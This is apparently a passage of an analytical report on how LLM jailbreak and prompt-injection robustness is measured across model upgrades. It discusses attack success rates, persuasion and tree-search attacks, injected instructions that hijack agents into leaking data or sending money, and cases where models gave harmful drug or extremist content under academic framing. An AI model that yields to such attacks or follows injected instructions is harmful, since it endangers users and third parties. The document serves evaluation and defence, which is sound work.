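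Three runs on each of two models give six success rates. If the models were equally robust, any three of the six runs would be equally likely to have the three highest rates. There are 6! / (3! × 3!) = 20 ways to choose three runs out of six. In one of them, the three highest rates all belong to Gemma 3, and in another they all belong to Gemma 2. Even a perfect separation, which Mitra found, therefore has a p-value of 2/20, or 0.10. With a fourth run on each model, there would have been 70 combinations, and a perfect separation would have had a p-value of 2/70, or about 0.03.

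The original p-value came from a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the results, but three runs provide very little to resample. The 23-point rise from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 passed the test, while the 35-point fall from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 did not, even though the runs on Gemma 4 varied less than those on Gemma 2, which suggests the test was unreliable.

The unaltered requests are better statistical evidence for the decline. The baseline rates correspond to about 21 harmful responses out of 400 for Gemma 2 and 45 for Gemma 3, a difference of roughly three standard errors. The same unreliable judge produced these figures, but they don't depend on the chance results of three searches.

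The baseline also weakens Mitra's claim that static benchmarks would miss the setback in Gemma 3 entirely, since a fixed list of plain requests revealed it.

### Size, image input and the kind of harm

Besides being trained differently, Gemma 3 is a third larger than Gemma 2 and accepts images, which the first two generations do not. Mitra suspected that adding image input had disrupted the model's safety training, but Gemma 4 also accepts images and was the hardest to break, so image input does not always weaken a model. Changes in the training data or in post-training could explain the decline in robustness equally well, but only Google could check this.

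Huang and colleagues found that small models sometimes resist attacks only because they lose track of the instructions. A larger model may therefore have a higher ASR even if it is no more willing to help. This is unlikely to fully explain Gemma 3's results, since it also refused fewer attacks than Gemma 2. Google also released 27-billion-weight models in both generations, so the two can be compared at equal size.

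The changes varied by type of harm. The original figures measure how often each model did not refuse, whether or not its response was harmful.

| Attacks not refused | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 33.3% | 28.7% | 99.1% | 76.9% |
| Cybercrime | 97.2% | 72.2% | 100% | 48.1% |
| Chemical and biological | 40.7% | 31.5% | 54.6% | 0% |
| Harassment | 33.3% | 22.2% | 28.7% | 1.9% |

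Gemma 3 almost stopped refusing attacks that asked for misinformation, and Gemma 4 only partly recovered. Under the revised rule, Gemma 4 still produced harmful misinformation in 52.8% of these cases, compared with an overall attack success rate of 12.3%. Misinformation probably accounts for more than half of the successful attacks on Gemma 4, the most robust model in the family.

The cybercrime results show why the rule for counting an attack as successful matters. Most of the harmful responses from the first three generations were in this category, but hardly any of Gemma 4's were, although it refused only about half of these attacks. It often responded but apparently gave the attacker little. Chance also had a large effect. Gemma 4 did not refuse 2.8%, 50.0% and 91.7% of cybercrime attacks in the three runs, so a tester who ran the search only once could have reported almost any result.

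### Whether attacks carry over between generations

The original paper reported that 44% to 46% of the attacks replayed from other generations worked on Gemma 3 and about half worked on Gemma 1. It described the Gemma 1 result as a sign of long-standing weaknesses. These figures again counted harmless responses as successes. When only harmful responses count, the transfer rate between any two generations falls to between 1.4% and 7.9%, and Gemma 4 has the lowest rates, at 1.4% to 2.8%.

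Some of these rates are lower than those for requests with no attack. On Gemma 3, for example, the unaltered requests succeeded 11.3% of the time, more often than the attacks from any other generation. The comparison is rough, because the stored attacks and the 400 requests contain different proportions of each kind of harm. Still, a disguise developed for one model plausibly mostly hinders the request on another, which may fail to decode it and produce nothing useful.

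Old attacks can still be useful to an attacker. *REPRO* (2026), a paper on another automated attack method, reports that attacks found on xAI's Grok-2 often worked on Grok-3 and Grok-4.1 with minimal adaptation. The researchers did not measure how often, and an adapted attack is not a pure replay. The two findings are compatible because an attack's exact wording may fail on the next version while the idea behind it still works.

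### Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

For *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence worked with hosted models and on a much larger scale. Franco assembled 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and used two methods on all three Anthropic models. In tree search, an attacking model writes several versions of a request and develops the promising ones further based on the target's responses. In persuasion, the attacking model rewrites the request once as a persuasive appeal, without feedback. Franco tried each method once per request, making 15,652 attempts on each model.

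The tests on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 also included fixed disguises, such as encoded text and standard role-play templates. These succeeded in 0.17% of about 47,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. If the tests had used only such disguises, both models would have looked nearly unbreakable.

A fast model first flagged apparent successes during the attacks. Five judge models from five companies other than Anthropic then reviewed the flagged responses, and an attempt counted as a success if at least four judges classified the response as harmful.

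| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| ASR, persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| ASR, both methods | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

Franco describes an improvement from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, followed by a reversal in Fable 5.1. Only the change from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is an upgrade within one product line. Anthropic sells Opus and Fable side by side, and the successor to Opus 4.8 is Opus 5, which Franco did not test. The comparison with Opus 4.8 can help customers choose between models, but it is weak evidence of whether Anthropic's successive versions are getting more robust.

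The most striking change is in persuasion, where 33 of the 7,826 appeals succeeded against Fable 5 and 597 succeeded against Fable 5.1, an 18-fold increase. Against Fable 5.1, one rewrite without feedback worked nearly as often as a full tree search.

Random variation is a smaller concern here than in the Gemma study. Mitra's search builds one collection of attacks per run, so a lucky discovery can affect many of its cells. Tree search starts again for each request, so luck largely averages out over thousands of requests. Franco ran each campaign only once, but chance is very unlikely to explain a rise from 33 successes to 597.

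### Counting only the prompts that drew an answer

The models differed greatly in how often they returned any text. Opus 4.8 did so in 91.0% of attempts, Fable 5 in 56.1% and Fable 5.1 in 76.4%. An empty reply can't be harmful, so it lowers the ASR:

ASR = share of attempts answered × share of answers that are harmful

"Answered" here means only that the reply contained some text. A written refusal counts as an answer.

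| Harmful share of answers | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Under tree search, Fable 5 loses most of its advantage over Opus 4.8. Dividing Fable 5's attack success rate (ASR) by the harmful share of its answers shows that it answered only about 52% of the attempts. Fable 5.1 answered about 72%. Its ASR was 1.74 times Fable 5's because it answered 1.41 times as often and its answers were 1.24 times as likely to be harmful.

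For persuasion, the gap in harmful answers remains. Fable 5.1 answered about 1.3 times as often as Fable 5, but its answers were harmful almost 14 times as often. Fable 5 left roughly 3,040 persuasive appeals unanswered. If it had answered them all, nearly one in five of those answers would have had to be harmful to match Fable 5.1's total, compared with one in 145 of the answers it did give.

The adjusted rates also have a weakness, because each model answered a different set of prompts. Franco refers to prompts that all the models answered, but the calculation uses each model's own answers. If Fable 5 left the most dangerous prompts unanswered, its remaining prompts were an easier test. Comparing only requests that both models answered would reduce this problem. Feng and colleagues took a similar approach with coding agents, comparing them only on tasks that both could do.

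### Where the empty replies came from

An empty reply may come from the model or from a filter around it, and anyone testing whether retraining made the model weaker needs to know which. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 both have such filters, called classifiers, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. If a classifier blocks a request before the model has written anything, the API returns a normal response with no content and gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that the model's own refusals can carry the same code. A separate field names the classifier, if one was involved. Franco's results don't sort the empty replies by this field.

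The cybersecurity results most clearly suggest a filter. The classifiers that Anthropic documented at Fable 5's launch covered cybersecurity, biology and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. In Franco's cybersecurity category, the attack success rate over both methods was 9.24% for Opus 4.8, 0.28% for Fable 5 and 1.17% for Fable 5.1. A filter on the two Fable models would produce these lower rates.

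But those filters can hardly explain all the empty replies. Fable 5's replies were empty 44% of the time, yet only about 9% of Franco's requests concerned cybersecurity, and the benchmark has no separate category for biology. Opus 4.8 returned nothing in 9% of attempts, although it is not on Anthropic's list of models with these filters. Some empty replies may have come from the models themselves, from filters that Anthropic had not yet documented, or from faults in the hosted gateway Franco used.

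Anthropic also changed the filters between the two Fable models. According to its *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of its coding tool should see about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity filters than with the previous safeguards on Fable 5. This may be one reason Fable 5.1 answered more often. The change doesn't explain the rise in successful persuasion, which was steepest outside the areas those filters covered. The success rate of persuasion rose from 0.5% to 15.7% for requests about crime and economic harm, and from 0.6% to 11.3% for requests about ethical and social harms, such as harassment.

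The evidence therefore suggests that the model changed as well as its filters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 supports this, reporting slightly more harmful responses than from Fable 5 in tests without the production filters.

The same filters also affected tests of ability. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when the testing company Vals AI counted refusals as failures instead of letting Opus 4.8 answer. Blocks improve the score in a jailbreak test, so a stricter filter can make the same weights look both less able and more robust.

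### The change of attacker

Franco attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in one round and Fable 5.1 some months later. Both rounds used attacking models without safety refusals, but Franco replaced Qwen3-32B with Qwen3.8-27B for the second because it was better and had become available. Any difference in results between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 could therefore come from the target, the attacker or both.

Franco gives three reasons why the difference in attackers is unlikely to explain the whole gap. First, both attackers are Qwen models of similar size. Second, a stronger attacker should not make a target look safer, yet the success rate of tree search on child-safety requests fell from 10.17% to 5.49%. Third, a stronger attacker should raise the success of both methods by about the same factor, but the gap was huge for persuasion and, according to the paper's limitations section, exactly zero for tree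 search when only answers were counted. The paper's own results contradict the figure of zero. They give 9.74% for Fable 5 and 12.07% for Fable 5.1, so the attacker may have had a modest effect even in tree search.

There is also no strong reason to expect the newer attacker to affect both methods equally. A weak attacker can learn from the target's replies and try again in tree search, but it gets only one attempt in persuasion, where success depends more on how well it writes. An attacker that writes better could therefore raise the persuasion rate much more than the tree-search rate. However, the old attacker's appeals worked on Opus 4.8 seven times as often as on Fable 5, so it could write some that worked. Fable 5.1 is probably more open to persuasion than Fable 5, but the newer attacker may also have contributed to the 18-fold difference. Attacking Fable 5 again with the newer attacker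 would settle the matter, but Franco had not done so.

A change of scorer may also have favoured Fable 5.1. In its tree-search campaign, the attacking model itself flagged apparent successes. The judges confirmed 93.8% of these, compared with 59.9% for Fable 5, which suggests that the new scorer flagged only clear cases. It may have missed some borderline successes that the old scorer would have sent to the judges.

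### How many judges have to agree

Gemini 3.8 Flash was the strictest of the five judges, confirming 20.0% of the flagged responses. The other four confirmed between 58.3% and 66.5%. Franco kept every vote and recalculated the ASR for each possible threshold.

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 2 | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
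| At least 3 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 is the most robust model at every threshold, so Fable 5.1 does worse than its predecessor whichever threshold is used. The threshold does change the order of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1. Opus 4.8 has the higher ASR when one or two votes are enough, and Fable 5.1 has the higher ASR when three or more are required. But at the two lowest thresholds the difference is under half a point, which could be chance, so the two models are closer to tied than reversed.

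The gap arises because the judges agreed more often about Fable 5.1. Among responses that at least one judge considered harmful, all five judges agreed on 41% for Fable 5.1 and 13% for Opus 4.8. The two models also failed on different subjects, which may have made agreement easier for one model than the other. Opus 4.8 was weakest on technical requests, with an ASR of 26.7% for phishing and ransomware, while Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation, at 45.6%. Fable 5 was the most robust overall but the worst of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%. A company should therefore check the rates for the harms its own users might attempt before choosing a model by its overall ASR.

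### When to replay and when to attack afresh

Franco's results show how a stored set of attacks can miss a new weakness. Only 33 persuasive appeals had worked on Fable 5. A set of the successful attacks from that round would have contained very little persuasion, so replaying it on Fable 5.1 could easily have missed the newer model's most striking weakness.

Replay is better at showing whether a particular weakness is still open. If a stored attack still works, the developer hasn't fixed the problem, and a stronger attacker can't be the explanation. Because the prompts stay the same, replay can also identify individual negative flips. It is also faster. Each of Mitra's searches took about four hours, while a replay took about eight minutes.

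The two approaches can also be combined. An attacker using persuasion never sees the target's replies, so its appeals are not tuned to any model, and replaying them doesn't disadvantage the older version. Sending the 7,826 appeals from Franco's first round to Fable 5.1 would show how much of the 18-fold increase remains when the attacker stays the same.

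## What developers and government testers report at each release

Outside testers such as Franco have to guess which part of a system stopped an attack, while developers can switch off a filter or look up which model wrote an answer. Developers publish some of what they learn in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic reports in its cards for Opus 5 (July 2026) and Fable 5.1 (September 2026) that prompt injection succeeded less often with each upgrade. But some scores for an unchanged model rose several-fold between the two cards because the company had changed the test.

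### Prompt injection figures for successive models

Gray Swan, a security company, runs public competitions in which people try to hijack AI agents. It worked with several developers and two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, to turn the results into the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark. In each scenario, an agent doing an ordinary task comes across a hidden instruction to do something irreversible, such as leaking private data or sending money. The benchmark replays competition attacks that worked on many models. Its score is the probability that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

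For coding and computer use, Anthropic uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. Anthropic's browser tests use attacks by professional red teamers. The score in these tests is the share of individual attempts that succeed, so it can't be compared with the benchmark score.

Anthropic also tests its models with additional safeguards against prompt injection. Small detectors called probes inspect the material an agent retrieves before the model acts on it. In the browser tests, a classifier also blocks dangerous actions.

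| Test | Attempts per scenario | Upgrade | ASR without injection safeguards | ASR with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, 28 scenarios | 15 | Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 | 5.5% → 2.0% | – |
| Gray Swan benchmark, 28 scenarios | 15 | GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.8% → 20.0% (public service) | – |
| Gray Swan benchmark, 37 scenarios | 15 | Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | 6.5% → 1.0% | – |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | 200 | Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 | 7.03% → 0.56% | 2.09% → 0.18% |
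| Coding, 40 scenarios | 200 | Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | 9.70% → 9.26% | 2.42% → 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | 86.87% → 56.87% | 34.09% → 12.80% |
| Computer use, 14 scenarios | 200 | Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 | 7.14% → 0.54% | 5.11% → 0.25% |
| Computer use, 14 scenarios | 200 | Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | 2.50% → 0.07% | 1.93% → 0.07% |
| Browser, 129 scenarios | 10 | Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 | 31.5% → 3.70% | 0.08% → 0% |
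| Browser, 110 scenarios | 10 | Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | 6.04% → 2.64% | 0.09% → 0% |

All the models in the table used extended reasoning. The GPT models ran through OpenAI's public service, which may include its own safeguards. The Fable rows show results with misuse filters, which make a large difference to the results.

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly the same rate, which fits the modest improvement Feng and colleagues found between them. The choice of GPT-5.6 variant matters more than the upgrade from GPT-5.5 to Sol. The other two variants, Terra and Luna, had rates of 30.4% and 43.9%, so moving from GPT-5.5 to Luna roughly doubled the rate on this benchmark.

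In the September card, the most robust model from another developer was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2%, while most others had rates between 24% and 53%. Comparing this with the July card's result for Gemini 3.1 Pro gives only weak evidence of whether Gemini is improving, because 3.1 Pro was a target in the competition that supplied the attacks, which puts it at a disadvantage.

A good result on one kind of task doesn't guarantee a good result on another. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 but with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity and biology, had achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark. But in browser tests published in July, without safeguards, 29.7% of attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded, slightly below the rate for Opus 4.8. The rate for Sonnet 5, a cheaper model, was 0.93%.

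### When the benchmark changes

Changes to the test have interrupted Anthropic's published series of results twice in a few months. When it released Sonnet 5 at the end of June, the company retired an older Gray Swan benchmark, Agent Red Teaming, because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases and the test could no longer distinguish one from the next. The replacement then grew from 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks in the July card to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks in the September card.

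Opus 5 appears in both cards, with a rate of 2.0% in July and 4.8% in September. Mythos 5 had a rate of 2.6% in July, and Fable 5, which has the same weights, had a rate of 6.5% in September. The rates rose by similar factors, about 2.4 and 2.5, which suggests that the new edition is simply harder.

In the September edition, the rate fell by almost four fifths, from 4.8% for Opus 5 to 1.0% for Fable 5.1. Comparing Fable 5.1's September rate with Opus 5's 2.0% on the July card would suggest that the risk had only halved. Opus 5's rate was 2.4 times as high in the September edition as on the July card. If Opus 4.8's rate had risen by the same factor, it would have been about 13%. This is a rough estimate, because it rests on two models and the September tests also included the misuse filters.

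Such breaks are hard to avoid because of how Gray Swan builds its benchmark. The benchmark needs attacks that people developed against current models, but such attacks, like Mitra's on Gemma, work unusually well on the models they were developed against. Anthropic therefore reports results only for models that were not targets, and in September it dropped some older models that recent competitions had included as targets. Each new competition updates the attacks but may remove models that would have served as a baseline.

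A developer can change a test without renaming it. In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 refused 89.0% of malicious requests in Claude Code. In September, after what it calls evaluation updates, it reported 83.6% for the same model. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% in the September test, 6.7 points more than Opus 5. Using the July figure for Opus 5 would shrink the gap to 1.3 points, but would compare results from different versions of the test.

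### An older model behind the newer name

Nearly all the answers in the coding tests of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came from a different model, so their similar attack success rates, 9.70% and 9.26%, are not evidence that Anthropic made no progress. When a filter for cybersecurity or biology blocks a request to one of the newer models, Anthropic's products can pass it to an older one, usually Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls this a fallback. The July tests left out fallbacks, while the September tests included them to match what users experience.

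| Coding attacks, extended reasoning on | ASR in July | ASR in September | Share answered by Opus 4.8 in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 2.68% | 57% |
| Mythos 5 (July), Fable 5 (September) | 0.45% | 9.70% | 99% |

Sonnet 5 never fell back to Opus 4.8, and its rate did not change. It therefore serves as a control, showing that the attacker and the scenarios worked as before. The other two rates rose with the share of requests that Opus 4.8 answered. Opus 4.8 had a rate of 7.03% when Anthropic tested it directly in July, so a system that uses it for 99% of answers should have a similarly high rate.

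The results for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 therefore both mostly measure Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 itself answered only 369 requests, and none of those attacks succeeded. The filter that protects against misuse by users also made the coding agent much easier for a third party to hijack. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

In the browser tests, Fable 5.1 fell back to Opus 4.8 in 11% of attempts, or about 121 out of 1,100. Of the 29 successful attacks, 20 were against Opus 4.8, so it failed in about 17% of the attempts it handled. Fable 5.1 failed in about 1% of the attempts it handled. The filter decides which requests go to which model, so the two groups of attempts may differ in difficulty, but a gap this large probably reflects a real difference between the models.

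Fallback doesn't always have this effect. On the Gray Swan benchmark, 23% of Fable 5.1's runs went to Opus 4.8. One attack succeeded in those 1,653 runs and four in the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 handled itself, so the success rates were almost the same. The benchmark result is therefore reasonable evidence about Fable 5.1 itself, although its exact rate is uncertain because only five attacks succeeded in total.

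### A stronger attacker and a corrected setting

Gray Swan trains Shade against earlier Claude models and then runs it unchanged on the newest ones. Like any replay, this favours the newer models. For the September card, Gray Swan also ran a version of Shade trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The success rate rose from 2.68% to 90.93% against Opus 5 and from 0.3% to 19.47% against Sonnet 5.

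The ranking of the models also changed. Opus 5 was more robust than Fable 5.1 against the old attacker but less robust against the new one, which succeeded in 56.87% of attempts on Fable 5.1. All the successes against Fable 5.1 came from requests that Opus 4.8 answered. Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of requests, so the attacker must have succeeded in roughly nine out of ten of those.

None of the attacks worked in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. However, the filter had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking, so the remaining attacks may have been weaker. Running the attacker on Mythos 5.1, the same model without some of the filters, would show how robust the weights are.

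The setup deliberately favored both attackers, which trained on the test scenarios themselves and had 200 attempts at each. Anthropic regards the stronger attacker's results as a stress test, not an estimate of what happens in practice. It plans to use this attacker in its main coding test, which will start another new series of results. However, the September card reports results from both attackers on the same models, so readers can see how much of the jump in success rates comes from the attacker.

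Gray Swan also found an error in its earlier tests. A change in the default setting of Anthropic's API had left reasoning on in runs labelled as having no reasoning. In the July card, reasoning appeared to make little difference to Opus 5 in computer use, where attacks succeeded 0.54% of the time with reasoning and 0.39% without it. The corrected rates were 0.18% with reasoning and 3.57% without it. Operators who had turned reasoning off to save money because they trusted the July figures were running a much less robust agent than they thought. The corrected estimate is rough, because the test has only 14 scenarios and attacks on the model without reasoning succeeded in only four of them.

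The browser series also changed, with the number of scenarios falling from 129 to 110 and fallback included in the September tests. Attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5 in July but 6.04% of the time in September against Fable 5, which has the same weights. Comparing Mythos 5's July result with Fable 5.1's 2.64% in September would suggest an 11-fold improvement, but the two September results show an improvement of a little more than twofold.

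### Rates and relative claims

Developers don't always give figures. In one account of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says only that the model is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. In another, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. The share of requests not refused fell nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%.

These percentages measure the model's refusals, not the protection of the whole product. OpenAI had strengthened the classifiers around GPT-5.6, then put more work into the model for Astra. In normal use, classifiers would have checked some of the 41% of requests that GPT-5.6 Sol did not refuse, so the improvement for customers may be smaller than the difference in refusal rates.

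A developer may also add results to a system card after a release. In August, a month after GPT-5.6 Sol's release, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had added prompt injection results to the GPT-5.6 card. Few attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded, but attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often. Citations of a system card should therefore include the date of the copy used.

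Anthropic publishes many more rates, but its short summaries can still omit a regression. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. In the system card, Anthropic reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection evaluation, but warns that the new model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies the weak point as text that users paste into the chat. Resistance to instructions in web pages and tools improved.

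Pasted text is a plausible place for a new weakness. A model can learn to treat a web page as untrusted because it arrives through a tool, but pasted text arrives in the user's own message, which the model is supposed to follow. A company whose staff paste customer emails into Claude could therefore have become more exposed to attacks after an upgrade that improved every published benchmark score.

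### Better against hidden instructions, worse on plain requests

Fable 5.1 has the best result of any Anthropic model on the September edition of the Gray Swan benchmark. But Anthropic reports in the same card that the model gave more undesirable answers to single harmful requests than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic tested this with plain requests in seven languages and counted how often the response did not help with the harm.

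| Share of harmless responses | API, no system prompt | Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% |

Through the API, Fable 5.1 gave an undesirable answer 5.3% of the time, compared with 3.1% for Fable 5. The two models tied on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, where the system prompt contains safety instructions. Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5 on Claude.ai but worse through the API. A company that builds a product on the API without similar instructions gets the less favourable result.

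The two findings about Fable 5.1 are compatible because the tests measure different abilities. Prompt injection tests measure whether a model recognises and ignores instructions from someone other than the user, while harmful-request tests measure how much it helps a user who asks for something harmful. A model can therefore become better at resisting prompt injection while also becoming more accommodating to users.

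Anthropic's description of the failures supports this explanation. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 often refused the explicit request but then gave related practical details to reduce harm. In one case, it declined to name a dose for injection and then explained how to inject more safely. Anthropic's graders deliberately counted many such answers as failures, even when the model discouraged drug use. Fable 5.1 also refused none of the harmless requests in a matching test through the API. It seems to have become slightly more willing to help in general, although Fable 5 had refused almost none of those harmless requests either.

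Beyond drug advice, Anthropic's reviewers found the new model somewhat easier to sway with a framing that made a harmful request seem legitimate. For example, it was slightly more willing than Mythos 5 to speak as an extremist when the user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise. This fits the rise in successful persuasion that Franco measured independently.

The tests also covered different parts of the system, and neither result measures overall robustness. Anthropic ran the harmful requests without its production filters, while the prompt injection results include the misuse filters and fallback.

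Anthropic reports a similar split for Opus 5.5. It gave harmless responses to single requests slightly less often than Opus 5, again mainly because of questions about illegal drugs. Of the models compared in agent tests without production safeguards, it helped with legitimate security work most often and refused malicious requests least often.

### Expert time to find a universal jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also measures robustness by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Such a jailbreak works across a whole class of harmful requests. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the institute reported that the time needed to find one rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

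Time is a useful measure because it reflects the effort an attack takes. It also covers the whole system, including its filters, and testers can still use it to compare systems when ordinary attacks almost never succeed. But it depends on who does the testing. An expert who knows a developer's safeguards will work faster than a newcomer, and better attack tools will shorten the search even if the model stays the same. The measure also covers only the search for a jailbreak, which other people may be able to copy in minutes once it is found.

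The 40-fold rise compares only two models, and luck plays a large part in any single search. Suppose that testers search each model once and have a constant chance of success in every hour. If the two models were equally robust, the probability that the second search takes more than r times as long as the first would be:

P(T₂ / T₁ > r) = 1 / (1 + r)

For r = 40, this is 1/41, or about 2.4%, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the result and the newer model was probably harder to break. But under the same assumption, the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio runs from about 1 to about 1,560. The result is therefore weak evidence of how large the improvement was, and two models can't establish a trend.

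The institute has continued to work with developers. The sections under its name in Anthropic's card for Opus 5 cover the model's hacking ability and alignment, not how long it takes to find a jailbreak.

More recently, Anthropic hired a private company, Trajectory Labs, to attack Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards. The company's testers spent roughly 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak. In four sessions they obtained a working exploit, but only with the help of a second, less capable model. If the chance of success was constant here too, 74 hours without a universal jailbreak implies, with 95% confidence, that finding one would take at least about 25 hours on average. This figure can't be added to the institute's series because the testers and tasks were different.

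An automated attacker makes it easier to test each model with the same effort. Anthropic's can send up to 400 requests per session to the model under test. It finds out when a filter has blocked it and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. A program then checks whether the attacker achieved a concrete goal, such as encrypting a victim's files. When Anthropic changed the set of tasks for the September card, it retested Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5 alongside Fable 5.1, with eight runs per model. It found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5.

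## Detecting updates that nobody announced

A system card describes a model around the time of its release. If attacks on the same model name succeed more often three months later, testers have to find out whether the model changed or the difference came from chance or from the test. Repeating a full set of attacks every day would cost too much, since Franco's comparison took more than 15,000 attempts per model. Several research groups have therefore built cheap tests that detect changes in a model's behaviour but don't measure how those changes affect robustness.

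### Early evidence that services change

In *Did the Model Change?* (2021), Chen, Cai and colleagues tested commercial services that recognise speech, facial expressions or the sentiment of a text. They used the same datasets in spring 2020 and a year later, so only the services could have changed. Accuracy changed by more than 1% in 12 of the 36 combinations of service and dataset. Amazon's sentiment service improved on three collections of reviews and got worse on a fourth. The accuracy of IBM's speech service fell by 7%, partly because the newer version mistook "four" for "five" more often. Chen and colleagues recommend comparing each type of error, because total accuracy can stay the same while one error replaces another.

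The best-known study of this kind, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 became much better at the task. GPT-4 also became less willing to answer sensitive questions, and both models made more formatting mistakes in code.

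Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that a model's behaviour can change without a loss of ability. The first version of the study had tested only prime numbers, so a model that merely switched its usual answer from "prime" to "composite" would have seemed to lose the ability to identify primes. The 84% and 51% come from a revised version with equal numbers of primes and composites. A model that always gives the same answer would score 50% on that set, so the June result is consistent with the objection, although the March result shows that the older version did better than that. Much of the code had failed because the June version wrapped it in formatting marks, not because the code itself was wrong. Both sides agreed that the model's behaviour had changed, and this matters more for tracking robustness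 than their dispute does. Attack results from March no longer described the model in June.

OpenAI offered the March and June models as separate dated versions, but a change is harder to notice when the model's name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API name. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

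### Comparing samples of answers

A language model usually gives varied answers to the same prompt, so one unfamiliar answer proves nothing. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two whole collections of answers. One comes from the service under test, and the other comes either from a trusted copy of the model or from the same service at an earlier date. In their main simulations, they used 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, they count the positions at which both have the same token. The distance between the two collections is then:

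D = average match within the old answers + average match within the new answers − 2 × average match between old and new answers

Suppose that two old answers match at 12 positions on average, two new answers also match at 12, and an old and a new answer match at only 9. D is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. For an unchanged model, D should be close to zero, though it will vary a little by chance. To measure this variation, the tester can use a permutation test, pooling all the answers, dividing them at random into two groups, recalculating D, and repeating this many times. If only 2% of the random divisions produce a D at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.02.

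In simulations with altered models, such as quantized ones, the test's median detection rate was 77.4%. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues then checked 31 endpoints, each a Meta Llama model as served by one provider. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's released weights. Each check cost less than a dollar.

Other researchers got worse results from the method. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the test caught quantized versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually only about 5%, which is the false-alarm rate that Gao and colleagues allow. The distance between two copies of the same model could also be large when they ran on different software. A detected difference therefore doesn't prove that a provider has swapped or altered the weights.

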